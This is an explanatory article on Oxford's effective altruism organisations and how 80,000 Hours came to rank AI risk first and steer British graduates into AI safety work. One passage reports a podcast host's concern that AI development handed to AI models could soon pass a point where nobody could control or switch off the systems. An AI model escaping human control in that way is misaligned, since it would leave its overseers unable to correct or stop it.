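# Oxford's effective altruism organisations and the route into British AI safety careers

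## The Oxford organisations and how they began

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and acts on the answer. Three of its main organisations began in Oxford between 2009 and 2012. Giving What We Can encourages people to give away a tenth of their income, and 80,000 Hours gives career advice. The Centre for Effective Altruism started as the charity that housed the other two and now runs conferences and supports local groups. Over the following decade, 80,000 Hours shifted its advice towards AI safety, the technical and policy work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI. The Oxford organisations thus became one possible source of people for this work in Britain, alongside university departments and the technology industry.

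The argument behind the movement is older than any of the three. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces it to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who wrote in 1972 about a child drowning within reach of a passer-by. Most people agree that the passer-by should ruin their clothes to save the child. Singer argued that they should therefore also give up larger comforts to save lives in distant countries, since distance makes no moral difference. His argument did not cover how to choose where to give. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which compares charities by the good they achieve. Earlier ratings were based on overheads and executive pay. The Oxford founders combined the duty to give with comparing charities by their results.

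### Giving What We Can

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 with William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, and Bernadette Young, a physician in training who was married to Ord. The organisation says it had 23 founding members. Singer and the development economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster joined in the first month.

Ord recruited with a talk called "Taking Charity Seriously". Benjamin Todd, then an Oxford student, heard it at a college chaplain's weekly talk. He described it in an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022. Ord began with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which represents one year of healthy life. The National Health Service will pay roughly £20,000 to secure one. Ord then showed the audience programmes that secured a healthy year for a tenth of that, then others that were ten times cheaper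 again, and finally the best options, which were perhaps a thousand times better value. He brought up the pledge only after this comparison, and Todd signed it about a week later.

The choice of a lifelong promise over a single appeal came out of Ord's academic work on consequentialism, the family of theories that judge conduct by its results. The University of Oxford's *Giving What We Can*, an account written in about 2013 for the national assessment of university research, sets out the reasoning. Ord concluded that long-term commitments matter more than individual acts. Someone who commits once no longer has to argue with themselves over every donation. This focus also explains what is wrong with never giving, which is hard to explain act by act because no single day without a donation stands out as wrong. The figure of ten per cent echoed the religious tithe. It was less than a strict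 consequentialist might demand, so more people were likely to keep to it, and they could spend the rest without guilt.

Members of Giving What We Can now promise to give at least 10% of their income until they retire, according to the organisation's *The 🔸10% Pledge*. They choose the recipients and record their gifts on a personal dashboard. The pledge is not legally binding. People who hesitate can take a trial pledge for between six months and five years, at a percentage they choose. A handful of people have taken a "Further Pledge" to give away everything above a fixed allowance. Early members pledged their tenth to aid for people in poor countries, but members may now give to any organisation they believe can do the most to improve the lives of others.

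Giving What We Can grew slowly at first. By its own account, 64 people had joined within a year, and volunteers ran everything until the summer of 2012. The 300th member joined in January 2013, and there were more than 7,000 members by March 2022 (University of Oxford, 2022). Membership passed 10,000 in August 2025 (Giving What We Can, *August News*, 2025). The latest figure is 11,476 lifetime members in 122 countries, plus 1,819 people on trial pledges (Giving What We Can, *A powerful community of effective givers*).

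Around 2013 the organisation's 326 members had pledged over $130 million, or about $400,000 each. This was a projection of what they would give over their whole careers, and many of them were young. By 2022, according to the university, members had pledged $2.5 billion and donated a little over $250 million.

### 80,000 Hours

If some charities do a thousand times more good than others with the same money, some careers may do far more good than others too. Todd says people around Giving What We Can thought this was an obvious next step. The question also mattered to him personally because he was choosing between a doctorate in climate economics and a job in investment, where he had done two internships. At a committee meeting, he mentioned that he was thinking of giving a talk on which career does the most good. MacAskill had been planning the same talk, and they wrote it together and gave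 it in February 2011.

MacAskill's half made the case for earning to give, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What's effective altruism* describes as making as much money as possible and donating most of it to the charities that do the most good per dollar. The argument relies on an idea called replaceability. When a graduate turns down a job at a charity, another able candidate usually takes it, so the graduate would have added only the difference between the two of them. But a banker who gives away half a salary has probably taken the place of someone who would have kept the money. Todd's half, which by his account nobody remembered, covered careers in research, government and policy, and advocacy, which might do even more good.

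Between 20 and 25 people came. Todd reckons that perhaps six of them "totally changed their careers", though he says the number depends on how one counts. He names five, all of whom went on to work for organisations that gave this kind of careers advice. Three of them, Richard Batty, Matt Gibb and Robbie Shade, joined MacAskill that summer to start an organisation called High Impact Careers. The other two were working at 80,000 Hours when Todd told the story in 2022.

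Accounts of the founding date differ. A reference article on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, gives July 2011 and names Todd and MacAskill as founders. Other accounts give October. The two dates probably mark different events. The group was working under its first name over the summer, and Todd recalls that it changed the name in about October, after he had returned to take charge. According to the forum article, the old name lasted "a year or so", but that is hard to reconcile with a press launch under the new name that November. Todd's version is more likely because, although he was speaking more than ten years later, he links the change to a particular university term and to the events before and after it.

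The new name came from a philosophy paper, which 80,000 Hours identifies as MacAskill's "Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference". MacAskill originally opened it by telling readers that they had about 70,000 hours in their careers, and a helper proposed that number as a name. Todd asked a friend, a professor of poetry, whether 70,000 or 80,000 sounded better, and the professor preferred the rhythm of 80,000. MacAskill then changed the paper to match. Working forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years comes to 80,000 hours.

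For the launch, the group copied Giving What We Can, which had won a lot of press coverage with the story of Oxford academics giving their money away. The group's story was that a banker who donates could do more good than a doctor or a charity worker. MacAskill went on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme, and the others stayed up all night to build a website before the broadcast. Coming soon after the financial crisis, the message annoyed people and spread widely. Todd says outsiders took 80,000 Hours to be about earning to give until 2015 or 2016. He now thinks the group should have skipped the media campaign, because talks at universities brought in most of the people who were serious about changing their plans.

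After the launch, Todd and his colleagues gave more talks, wrote a blog and met people one to one to discuss their plans. For a time they also collected pledges to pursue a high-impact career. They soon had to choose between running a moral campaign and an advice service, and they chose advice. Todd reasoned that many people already want to do good but lack information, and he says he tries not to think of the work as recruiting people to a movement. Advice does differ from recruitment, but an adviser who ranks careers by the good they do will still steer readers towards the ones at the top.

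### The Centre for Effective Altruism

By August 2011 both groups wanted to hire staff, but neither had a legal body that could employ anyone. They agreed to set up an umbrella charity with the working title "High Impact Alliance". That December the people involved voted on a shortlist of names, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won clearly. The vote also settled what to call the kind of person they had in mind, until then usually called a "super-hardcore do-gooder". The founders meant the Centre to exist only on paper, and nobody expected the public to hear much of either name.

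On 23 February 2012, the founders incorporated a company limited by guarantee, a common form for British charities because it has no shareholders. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, registered it as a charity on 20 November. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) reproduces its objects, the purposes for which a charity may lawfully spend its money. One is to make charities more effective, and another is to prevent or relieve poverty through research into its causes and remedies. An educational object describes the work of 80,000 Hours: "providing sources of information about the ethics of career choices". The list doesn't mention AI or future generations, but its opening clause lets the trustees pursue any purpose that English law counts as charitable, so the objects in this form left room for a change of cause.

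The Centre hired its first five employees, including Todd, to start in July 2012. The founders applied their theory to their own careers, as Todd's decision shows. His friend Matt was choosing between working at the Centre and at the trading firm Jane Street. Matt could earn more than Todd, and Todd seemed better suited to building an organisation, so Matt went to Jane Street and Todd went to 80,000 Hours. Matt became an early donor and paid for several salaries. Todd told 80,000 Hours that the first office was a balcony over a college dining hall, with some 200 people eating below, and that a later one was a tiny room behind an estate agent's.

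Two smaller projects, The Life You Can Save and Effective Animal Activism, joined the same charity early on. The Life You Can Save encourages giving to fight poverty. Effective Animal Activism grew out of an internship at 80,000 Hours and later became Animal Charity Evaluators.

According to Giving What We Can, the charity was renamed Effective Ventures (EV) to distinguish it from its community-building project, which kept the name Centre for Effective Altruism. References to the Centre from its first years may therefore mean the whole charity, while current ones mean only the project.

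### Poverty first, with AI risk nearby

In these early years, Giving What We Can focused its public work on global poverty. It compared charities and published a list of the most cost-effective, and its supporters opened chapters at Cambridge, Warwick, Birmingham and several American universities. Ord advised Oxfam, joined a World Health Organization working group and spoke at the Oxford Union against the motion "This House would support Britain before Burundi", which lost by 270 votes to 70. The university's account of about 2013 lists dozens of his talks and meetings, none of them on AI. But the account was written to make the case for the social value of his work on poverty, so the omission is weak evidence about his other interests.

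The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied existential risks (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), including those from advanced AI. Ord had been a research associate there since 2006, three years before he launched the pledge. The institute gave Giving What We Can administrative help and hosted some of its events. doc.surf's *Effective altruism*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so a weak source, places the institute in a separate cluster with the Singularity Institute, an American group that worked on AI safety, and the web forum LessWrong. According to the article, this cluster began to converge in the late 2000s with the people around the Oxford pledge and careers work. Ord's roles at both the institute and Giving What We Can are firmer evidence of contact, though they do not show how much the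 early pledgers talked about AI.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority because so many people may live in it, later connected the two clusters. It extends Singer's argument from distance in space to distance in time. Anyone who accepts it and compares causes by the good that extra effort would do has to compare a small reduction in extinction risk with a malaria programme. Reducing extinction risk can come out far ahead, but the result depends on guesses about probabilities, which can't be checked the way the cost of a healthy year of life can. 80,000 Hours eventually made this comparison and ranked AI first.

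### The organisations today

The three have largely separated. Giving What We Can became independent of EV on 31 August 2024, according to its announcement. It still promotes the pledge and runs a donation platform. It gained about 1,100 new 10% pledgers in 2025 and hopes for roughly 1,500 in 2026, according to its *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026).

The Centre for Effective Altruism looks after the movement as a whole. It organises the EA Global conferences, supports student and city groups, and runs the EA Forum and an Oxford office building, Trajan House. In July 2025 it also took over EA Funds, which makes grants for causes including animal welfare, global health and the long-term future. The Centre's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) gives a staff of 66 at the end of 2025, up from 42 a year before, and spending of $21.8 million. The Centre was then the last project inside EV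 and planned to leave by the middle of 2026.

80,000 Hours left EV on 1 April 2025 and now consists of a non-profit company, which runs its website, podcast, job board and one-to-one advice, and a charity that handles donations. When it announced the split, 80,000 Hours (2025) said it had recently sharpened its focus on careers that help AI go well. Its new board of directors included Konstantin Sietzy, then deputy director of talent and operations at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI.

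## How 80,000 Hours came to put AI risk first

80,000 Hours began with advice about money. On the day of MacAskill's radio interview in November 2011, 80,000 Hours (2011) told people who wanted to make a difference to "Become a banker. An ethical banker." The interviewer, John Humphrys, objected that by this reasoning everyone should go into banking and nobody should work for a charity. 80,000 Hours replied in *Today Show* (2011) that he had misunderstood the argument, which concerns what one more graduate should do, given what all the others are doing. If enough bankers gave away their salaries, charities would run short of staff before they ran short of money, and the next graduate would do better to join one.

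The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *Banking as an ethical career* (2011) counted more than 40 members of 80,000 Hours, not all of whom planned to become bankers. Two years later, *Should students become bankers to end poverty* (2013), in the Manchester student newspaper The Mancunion, calculated that a banker at the lower end of the pay scale could buy £6 million worth of malaria nets over a career and save 4,000 lives, which works out at £1,500 a life.

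In a July 2015 post, 80,000 Hours (2015) set out to correct the impression that it was mainly about earning to give. It said that the proportion of people it thought should do this had fallen over time. The post included a straw poll that asked staff what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. MacAskill answered 15% and Todd 20%, and the median was 15%. The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* reported that MacAskill also admitted that pushing the idea so heavily had been "a marketing strategy".

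The advice changed because the movement had more money than before and too few people to use it. In its annual review, 80,000 Hours (2016) reported that three of the people it had advised each intended to donate more than $100 million over their lifetimes. It said it aimed to fill talent gaps more than funding gaps. One of its examples was Michael Page, a lawyer in Washington who gave away most of his income. After reading its post on talent gaps, he left law and became one of the most senior people at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

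This change made the choice of problem much more important. A banker can switch donations from malaria to AI in an afternoon, but someone who works on a problem directly has to choose it before choosing a degree or a job, and changing later is difficult. 80,000 Hours therefore needed a ranking of problems reliable enough to base a career on.

### The year AI reached the top

80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?*, an early attempt to rank causes, is undated but uses figures from 2011 and 2012. It gave eleven causes marks out of five for importance, tractability (how far extra effort would help) and uncrowdedness. Research into priorities and the promotion of effective altruism shared first place. Global catastrophic risks came third and global health sixth. AI appeared only in the entry on catastrophic risks, alongside synthetic biology, as one of the new technologies that might prove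 most dangerous. 80,000 Hours called this "an unusual view we take seriously".

Catastrophic risks scored only two for tractability, because nobody knew which measures would reduce them and research into a danger could bring it closer. 80,000 Hours also warned readers of a possible conflict of interest, since its parent charity worked on both top-ranked causes.

80,000 Hours moved AI risk to first place in 2016. It first published its article on comparing problems that April, according to the archive list in its *Prioritisation frameworks*. By December it had written nine new problem profiles and scored each area on a new quantitative framework, according to its review of that year. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site for the movement, cites the resulting list of ten areas in *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. AI risk came first and health in developing countries last. On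 80,000 Hours' assumptions, work on AI risk was more than a thousand times as promising as work on health in developing countries. The organisation's 2025 announcement also gives 2016 as the year, and the documents from the time fit these later accounts.

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd explains the timing. He and his colleagues had followed the issue for years, but in 2016 a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected, and many AI researchers began to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes. Robert Wiblin, who wrote the organisation's profile of the problem, recalled that some experts had expected mastering Go to take at least another decade.

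Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, also made AI a major priority. It announced the decision in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, where it judged the cause by importance, neglectedness and tractability. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the foundation created this framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers already worked on AI risk. The two organisations' agreement is therefore weaker support for prioritising AI than it looks, because people who share a method and talk to each other will often reach the same answer, whether or not it is right.

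### How the framework works

The framework estimates how much good one extra person would do by working on a problem. This is hard to guess directly, so 80,000 Hours splits it into three ratios:

Good done per extra worker = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional rise in resources) × (proportional rise in resources ÷ extra worker)

The first ratio is called scale, the second solvability and the third neglectedness. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* shows that multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves only the good done per extra worker. The exact version came slightly after the ranking, in February 2017, when 80,000 Hours redefined solvability as the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve. It had previously scored solvability by qualitative judgement.

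An example with made-up figures shows how the ratios interact. Problem A is a common disease, and problem B is a rare industrial poison.

| Invented example | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years of life gained if solved | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share solved by doubling the workforce | 10% | 1% |
| People already working on it | 10,000 | 100 |
| Rise in the workforce from one extra person | 0.01% | 1% |
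| Healthy years gained per extra person | 10 | 200 |

One more person does twenty times as much good on problem B as on problem A because B is more neglected, with a hundredth as many people working on it. B is only twice as large in scale, and it is a tenth as solvable.

Suppose people follow this advice and the field around problem B grows. If each doubling of the workforce still solves another 1% of the problem, an extra person adds 20 healthy years once 1,000 people work on it. At 2,000 people, an extra person does the same amount of good on either problem, and at 10,000, they do five times as much good on problem A. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish in roughly this way, because the first people take the best opportunities. The ranking also depends on the guess about solvability. If doubling the original hundred workers solved 0.05% of problem B instead of 1%, its lead would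 disappear.

80,000 Hours replaces the raw numbers with scores in which every two points stand for a factor of ten, so the scores can be added instead of multiplied. Wiblin gave AI risk 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. According to the scoring tables, these scores mean that solving the problem completely would cut the risk of extinction by about three percentage points, that about 100 people or $10 million a year were going into it, and that doubling this effort would solve 1% of it. Together, these figures imply that one extra person reduces the risk of extinction by about three in a million. 80,000 Hours warns against relying on such absolute figures and uses the scores only for comparison.

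About 1,000 people now work on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions and under control, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. In the organisation's table, the rise from 100 people to 1,000 lowers the neglectedness score by two points. If nothing else had changed, a newcomer would now do about a tenth as much good as in Wiblin's time. AI would still rank well ahead of global health, which it led by more than a thousandfold. But it might no longer lead closer rivals, such as preventing engineered pandemics, unless the danger from AI now looks larger or easier to reduce.

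### Where the ranking is weakest

The comparison between AI and malaria depends mostly on longtermism. Todd illustrates this with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if future generations count too. The scoring table builds in a view on how much future generations count, because it gives the same score to cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point as to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours calls such exchange rates "extremely uncertain" and invites readers with other values to use their own. Giving future people less weight lowers the score for AI but barely changes the score for malaria.

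A problem's score also depends on how it is defined. "Combating malaria" scores better than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of that field, so anyone who wants a favourable result can choose a definition that produces one. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives too much weight to how few people work on a problem. The organisation accepts part of this point. It regards neglect as a good sign only when others have ignored a problem for bad reasons, since experts may have stayed away because the work is hopeless.

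The director of the organisation's website explained in the EA Forum discussion *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* that she surveys staff and outside advisers about the ranking and then makes the final editorial decision herself. The three ratios are therefore better understood as a way of organising these judgements than as a formula that directly produces the published ranking. They also let readers see which judgement a critic disagrees with.

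Personal fit is a fourth factor. According to 80,000 Hours, the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the typical worker, which is worth two to four points. In the invented example, someone thirty times better suited to problem A than to problem B should choose A, despite B's twentyfold lead. Fit can therefore outweigh a moderate gap between problems, but it would have had much less effect on the thousandfold gap of 2016. Readers who accepted that figure had good reason to at least look into AI.

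### From a ranking to careers in Britain

80,000 Hours began steering people towards AI before it finished the ranking. In 2015 it identified a lack of technical AI safety researchers as one of the movement's most serious shortages and published a review of that career. It released its AI profile in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, which recommended research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics. By the end of 2017 technical AI safety was its largest focus area, according to its *Annual review December 2017*, and it had also published a guide to AI policy.

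British readers could follow this advice without going abroad. Nick Robinson, who studied philosophy at Cambridge, expected to become a teacher or perhaps work for a development charity. He discovered effective altruism through Giving What We Can and grew worried about AI, but saw no way to contribute. After 80,000 Hours published a review of data science careers, he taught himself the subject from online courses and joined ASI Data Science, which was run by members of the movement and was planning to train AI safety researchers.

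Chris Cundy, a Cambridge physicist, gave up plans for a physics doctorate and took a master's degree in machine learning. He told 80,000 Hours that its workshops had helped by presenting work on global catastrophes as entirely reasonable, when he had usually heard it presented as contrarian. 80,000 Hours chose both cases from its highest-rated successes, so they show how the advice could work but not how often it did.

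80,000 Hours developed its policy advice later. In its 2016 review, it said it still wanted to write reviews of all the major policy careers. A year later it said that two people already working in government planned to focus more on AI safety after reading its material and talking to its staff, though it did not name the country. By then it had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. Much of its advice on AI careers was general, so British readers had to apply it to British employers themselves. Those employers then included the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, neither of which was part of government.

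### The 2025 shift

For almost ten years, 80,000 Hours ranked AI first but kept publishing advice about other problems. In March 2025 it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can. Existing articles on other subjects would stay online, but the organisation would write few new ones and do "little to no" research into careers outside AI. Jobs in other fields would have to meet a higher standard to appear on its job board. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons could still qualify if it helped the arrival of AGI go well.

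80,000 Hours announced the change because it thought AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. This added timing to the framework, whose three ratios contain no dates. A deadline reduces the value of any plan that produces results after it, such as a long doctorate followed by slow promotion at a university. It also makes early work more valuable if laws and customs are still taking shape, because they are easier to influence before they settle.

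Neither effect requires AGI by 2030 to be likely. A one-in-five chance of a short deadline can justify acting early if work done after the deadline would be useless. But there is also a four-in-five chance of a longer deadline, in which case someone who skipped the doctorate may be less useful for decades. The argument is therefore stronger for some people hurrying than for everyone doing so. 80,000 Hours accepted this and said it still did not think everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI.

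80,000 Hours has since pushed back its AGI forecast but kept the same strategy. In early 2026 it changed "AGI by 2030" in the announcement to "AGI within the next decade". It explained in a footnote that it now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and that it gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

In May 2026, 80,000 Hours restated that strategy for the longer term. It named AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power and biological threats made worse by AI as the most pressing problems in the world "by a considerable margin". It argued that the issue was neglected, because only a few thousand people worked on it, and tractable, because the institutions around AI were still forming. Its target readers were unusually able English speakers, typically aged 18 to 45, with an impartial concern for others. This time it wrote that AI able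 to do most economically valuable mental work would probably exist by 2040. It said it had deliberately chosen a cautious date so that the document would not become outdated.

### The appeal for 2027

In the autumn, Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the organisation's podcast, recorded an appeal to listeners who believed that superintelligence might be only a year or two away. She used to answer "Yeah, maybe" when people asked her whether to move into AI safety. Now she asked listeners to make a plan within the week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She told people working on other important problems that it was painful to ask them to stop.

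Her case rests on the possibility that AI companies will soon hand AI development over to their own models. She thought this could lead, within 12 to 18 months, to a point after which nobody could control the systems or switch them off. She took her arithmetic on delay from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving. Someone who has a year left to make a difference and needs three months to change fields has nine useful months, and waiting another month loses about 11% of them.

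The sum is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that one year is left. With ten years left and the same three months of retraining, a month's delay would use up less than 1% of the working time left, and it would make sense to spend a year or two learning the field properly. Rodriguez said she honestly believed there might be only a year. That is much shorter than the timelines in the organisation's written forecasts from earlier in 2026, though her point of no return may not be the same event as the arrival of AGI. The appeal is her own and goes well beyond the May strategy.

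The recommended careers had also changed since 2016. Following Zabel, Rodriguez put most weight on influencing AI companies, on policy that can move quickly and on safety research that pays off soon. One of her examples was testing AI models at the AI Security Institute, a government employer that did not exist ten years earlier. A British graduate who took the advice then would most likely have started with a research degree. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of her organisation's biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she mentioned. She also warned that applicants might hear nothing back, and that many people drop out once they see how much work the change takes.

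### The dispute over the shift

The 2025 announcement drew a long objection on the EA Forum from a commenter named in 80,000 Hours' reply as Rocky. Rocky was convinced that the new direction was valuable, but wanted 80,000 Hours to launch it as a separate organisation under another name. Rocky argued that over thirteen years 80,000 Hours had earned people's trust as a place that could help them compare problems and find good work even if they didn't share its views on AI, and that smaller projects could not quickly replace it.

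In its reply on the Forum, 80,000 Hours said that it had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that the pressing question was what to do with the staff and website it already had. It had told readers for years that AI came first, but the site did not reflect how urgent it thought the problem was. This is a good answer to the charge that it gave up neutrality in 2025, because it had ranked AI first for nine years, and an adviser who has privately made up their mind serves people better by saying so. Another commenter said that, years earlier, 80,000 Hours had already largely narrowed its focus to threats to humanity's long-term future.

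The reply is less convincing about trust. People trusted the rankings partly because someone was still comparing problems. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours calls itself "cause-neutral" and says its priorities would change if AI stopped being the most pressing problem. But an organisation that does little or no research into careers outside AI will find it hard to notice when another problem becomes more pressing. In its early list of causes, 80,000 Hours itself warned that people who already work on a cause are likely to go on believing in it even when new evidence counts against it.

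Rocky also feared that people would find it harder to reach the rest of effective altruism, including its work on animals, poverty and nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours pointed to its career guide, soon to be published as a book, which still teaches readers to compare problems for themselves. It named other organisations that give careers advice, including Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, and said there was room for new ones. It also argued that a narrower focus might attract people its old approach had missed.

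The size of the loss depends on how many people came to effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. In its 2017 review, 80,000 Hours said that only 10% of people involved in the movement had first heard of it that way. If that was still true in 2025, most newcomers would have arrived by another route. The loss is more serious for careers outside AI, because a guide that nobody updates becomes less useful every year, and 80,000 Hours conceded that those fields would become more neglected. The change may have widened the route into AI safety, because people no longer have to be interested in malaria nets or donation pledges to find the advice relevant.

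The organisation has done least to explain what would make it reverse course. In its announcement, it promised to identify signs that the plan was going wrong and mentioned new information about the path of AI or its own results, but it gave no threshold for either. Its May 2026 strategy has no threshold either, only a general promise to follow the most pressing problem. Between the announcement and that strategy, the forecast behind the shift moved several years later, but the plan did not change. Keeping the plan may have been right, because the case for AI only ever required AGI by 2030 to be plausible. But outsiders cannot tell how much the evidence would have to change for the organisation to reverse course.

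80,000 Hours could use the framework to publish an estimate of how many people would have to be working on AI safety before the next recruit would do more good in, say, pandemic prevention. In the invented example, problem B loses its lead when its field reaches 2,000 people.

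## How 80,000 Hours places people in jobs, and what its figures show

80,000 Hours helps people find jobs working on the problems it ranks. It gives one-to-one advice, runs a job board and suggests candidates to employers, which it calls headhunting. These services are free for job-seekers, and a single career services team runs them all. According to the organisation's *Half-year update*, which covers the end of 2025, the team had 12 of its 50 staff.

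### From an article to an advising call

A graduate might first come across 80,000 Hours through an article, podcast episode or video. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 reported 6.6 million website visits in 2024 and about 560,000 newsletter subscribers by the end of that year. The website points readers towards next steps, such as applying for advice or for a particular job. The organisation spent $4.8 million in two and a half years on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorship. It cut this spending in 2025 after finding that the adverts did not attract its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted, so the size of its audience is a poor guide to how many careers it changes.

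The next step is to apply for a call with an adviser. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls, or about seven applications for every call, up from about three in 2020.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising applications | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Applications per call | 3.2 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Vacancies on the job board | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 |
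| Clicks on vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |

These ratios are only a rough guide to the chance of acceptance, because some people have several calls and some applications lead to a call the following year. But the service has clearly become more selective, and 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that it had raised its bar again. This makes its results harder to interpret, because if advisers choose the applicants most likely to succeed, many of those applicants would have done well without a call.

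During the call, the adviser asks about the person's plans and doubts, recommends options and may introduce them to people already in the field. Users rated the calls' usefulness at an average of 6.03 out of 7 in 2024, but this rating doesn't measure whether anyone changed jobs. Advisers have also begun to approach people who could contribute to AI safety soon, without waiting for them to apply. In late 2025 the team launched a test version of AdvisorBot, a chatbot that helps people prepare for a call and look through jobs.

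### The job board

The graduate can look for openings on the job board with or without having had a call. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found an opportunity there in 2024, a count that includes volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. The organisation thinks its tracking may miss up to two-thirds of placements, because it hears of them late or not at all. The true figure for 2024 could therefore be as high as 426, or one placement for every 13 vacancies, compared with one for every 39 on the known figure.

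A later survey suggests the count was too low. 80,000 Hours asked 91 organisations how useful they found the job board and learned of about 181 placements it had not known about. It did not break these down by year, so they can't simply be added to the 2024 total. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people from the job board made up about 20.8% of top candidates. This is a large share for one website, but top candidates are not necessarily hired, and the figure leaves out about half of the organisations surveyed. Employers also reported more weak applicants from the board than in 2024, though their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10.

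Even a complete count would record only where people found their jobs, not how many would soon have seen the same vacancies on employers' websites anyway.

### Headhunting

When 80,000 Hours headhunts for an employer, the hiring manager first fills in a form about the role. An AI system then searches 80,000 Hours' database for suitable people, and a member of staff checks the list and sends it to the manager, who decides whom to contact. 80,000 Hours does not pitch the job to candidates or help to assess them, so a graduate may not know about the search until an employer writes.

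80,000 Hours first offered this service from 2018 to January 2021, then paused it because early results suggested that advising was more cost-effective. It started again in 2023. By then it knew more candidates, and there were more jobs in AI safety and policy. It also expected powerful AI sooner, which made it favour services that produce results quickly.

Between the restart and its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, a success rate of 4.9%. This rate may understate how well the service works. There were 98 searches in 2023 and 129 in 2024, which leaves 264 in 2025, and many of the employers from 2025 may not have finished hiring. If all 24 placements came from the 227 older searches, the rate for those would be just over 10%. Employers may also have made hires they never reported.

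A "counterfactual placement" is a hire that would probably not have happened without the service that claims it. The review describes 15 cases in which 80,000 Hours believes the job would otherwise probably have stayed empty. In each, the employer hired someone whom it was not already considering and who had not applied by another route. This is good evidence that the employer would have missed that person, but weaker evidence that the job would have stayed empty, because the employer might have hired its next choice. The person hired might also have found another job in AI safety. The gain may then be small, by the replaceability argument that 80,000 Hours once used to recommend banking.

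Automation cut the staff time for a search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes, and 80,000 Hours ran 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, compared with a previous quarterly record of 47. By the end of the year it had decided that a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones, and it moved staff back to refining individual lists.

The service has grown since then. In August 2026 Lucia De Santis, who coordinated a set of job advertisements for 80,000 Hours, wrote that headhunting had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. The team had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter. *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, one of the advertisements, adds that hiring managers made contact more than 2,000 times in that quarter, or about 11 times per search. The 40 placements overlap with the earlier 24, because both totals include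 part of 2025.

De Santis also disclosed that roughly half of the people eventually hired for the roles 80,000 Hours searched for were never in its database of more than 16,000 candidates. These employers had asked 80,000 Hours for help, so their recruits are probably more likely to be people it knows than the recruits of employers that never ask. The people hired from outside the database may still have read its articles or used its job board. But the figure shows that much of the hiring in this field happens outside 80,000 Hours' own network, even among the organisations closest to it.

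All these totals are worldwide. 80,000 Hours breaks down its job-board placements by organisation, but neither the 2025 review nor the later update gives a figure for Britain. The organisation moved from the San Francisco Bay Area to London in 2019, but that is little evidence of where the people it helps end up working. The 2024 placements also include jobs on other problems, such as global health and animal welfare. As an illustration, if a fifth of the placements were in Britain and half of those were in AI safety or policy, the job board would account for about 14 people entering the British field that year, or about 43 if the true total was three times the known one. The field has only a few thousand people worldwide, so even 14 would be a noticeable addition.

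### How 80,000 Hours measured plan changes

For years, 80,000 Hours also tried to measure whether it changed the direction of people's careers, beyond placing them in jobs. It counted "plan changes", its term for people altering their careers because of its advice. Staff scored each change at 0.1, 1 or 10 according to its value, and at the end of 2017 they planned to add scores of 100 and 1,000. They called the total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". One change scored at 100 counted as much as a hundred scored at 1, so the total depended heavily on a few judgements about the most valuable cases.

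*Our mistakes*, a public list that 80,000 Hours maintained until early 2023, records how this system failed. In 2017 the organisation aimed to triple its total in a year while focusing on changes worth 10. Those changes took one to three years to appear, and it dropped the target halfway through the year.

In 2019, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people behind the most valuable changes in the 2018 review to ask in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that its impact on the changes it tracked was half what the 2018 evaluation had claimed.

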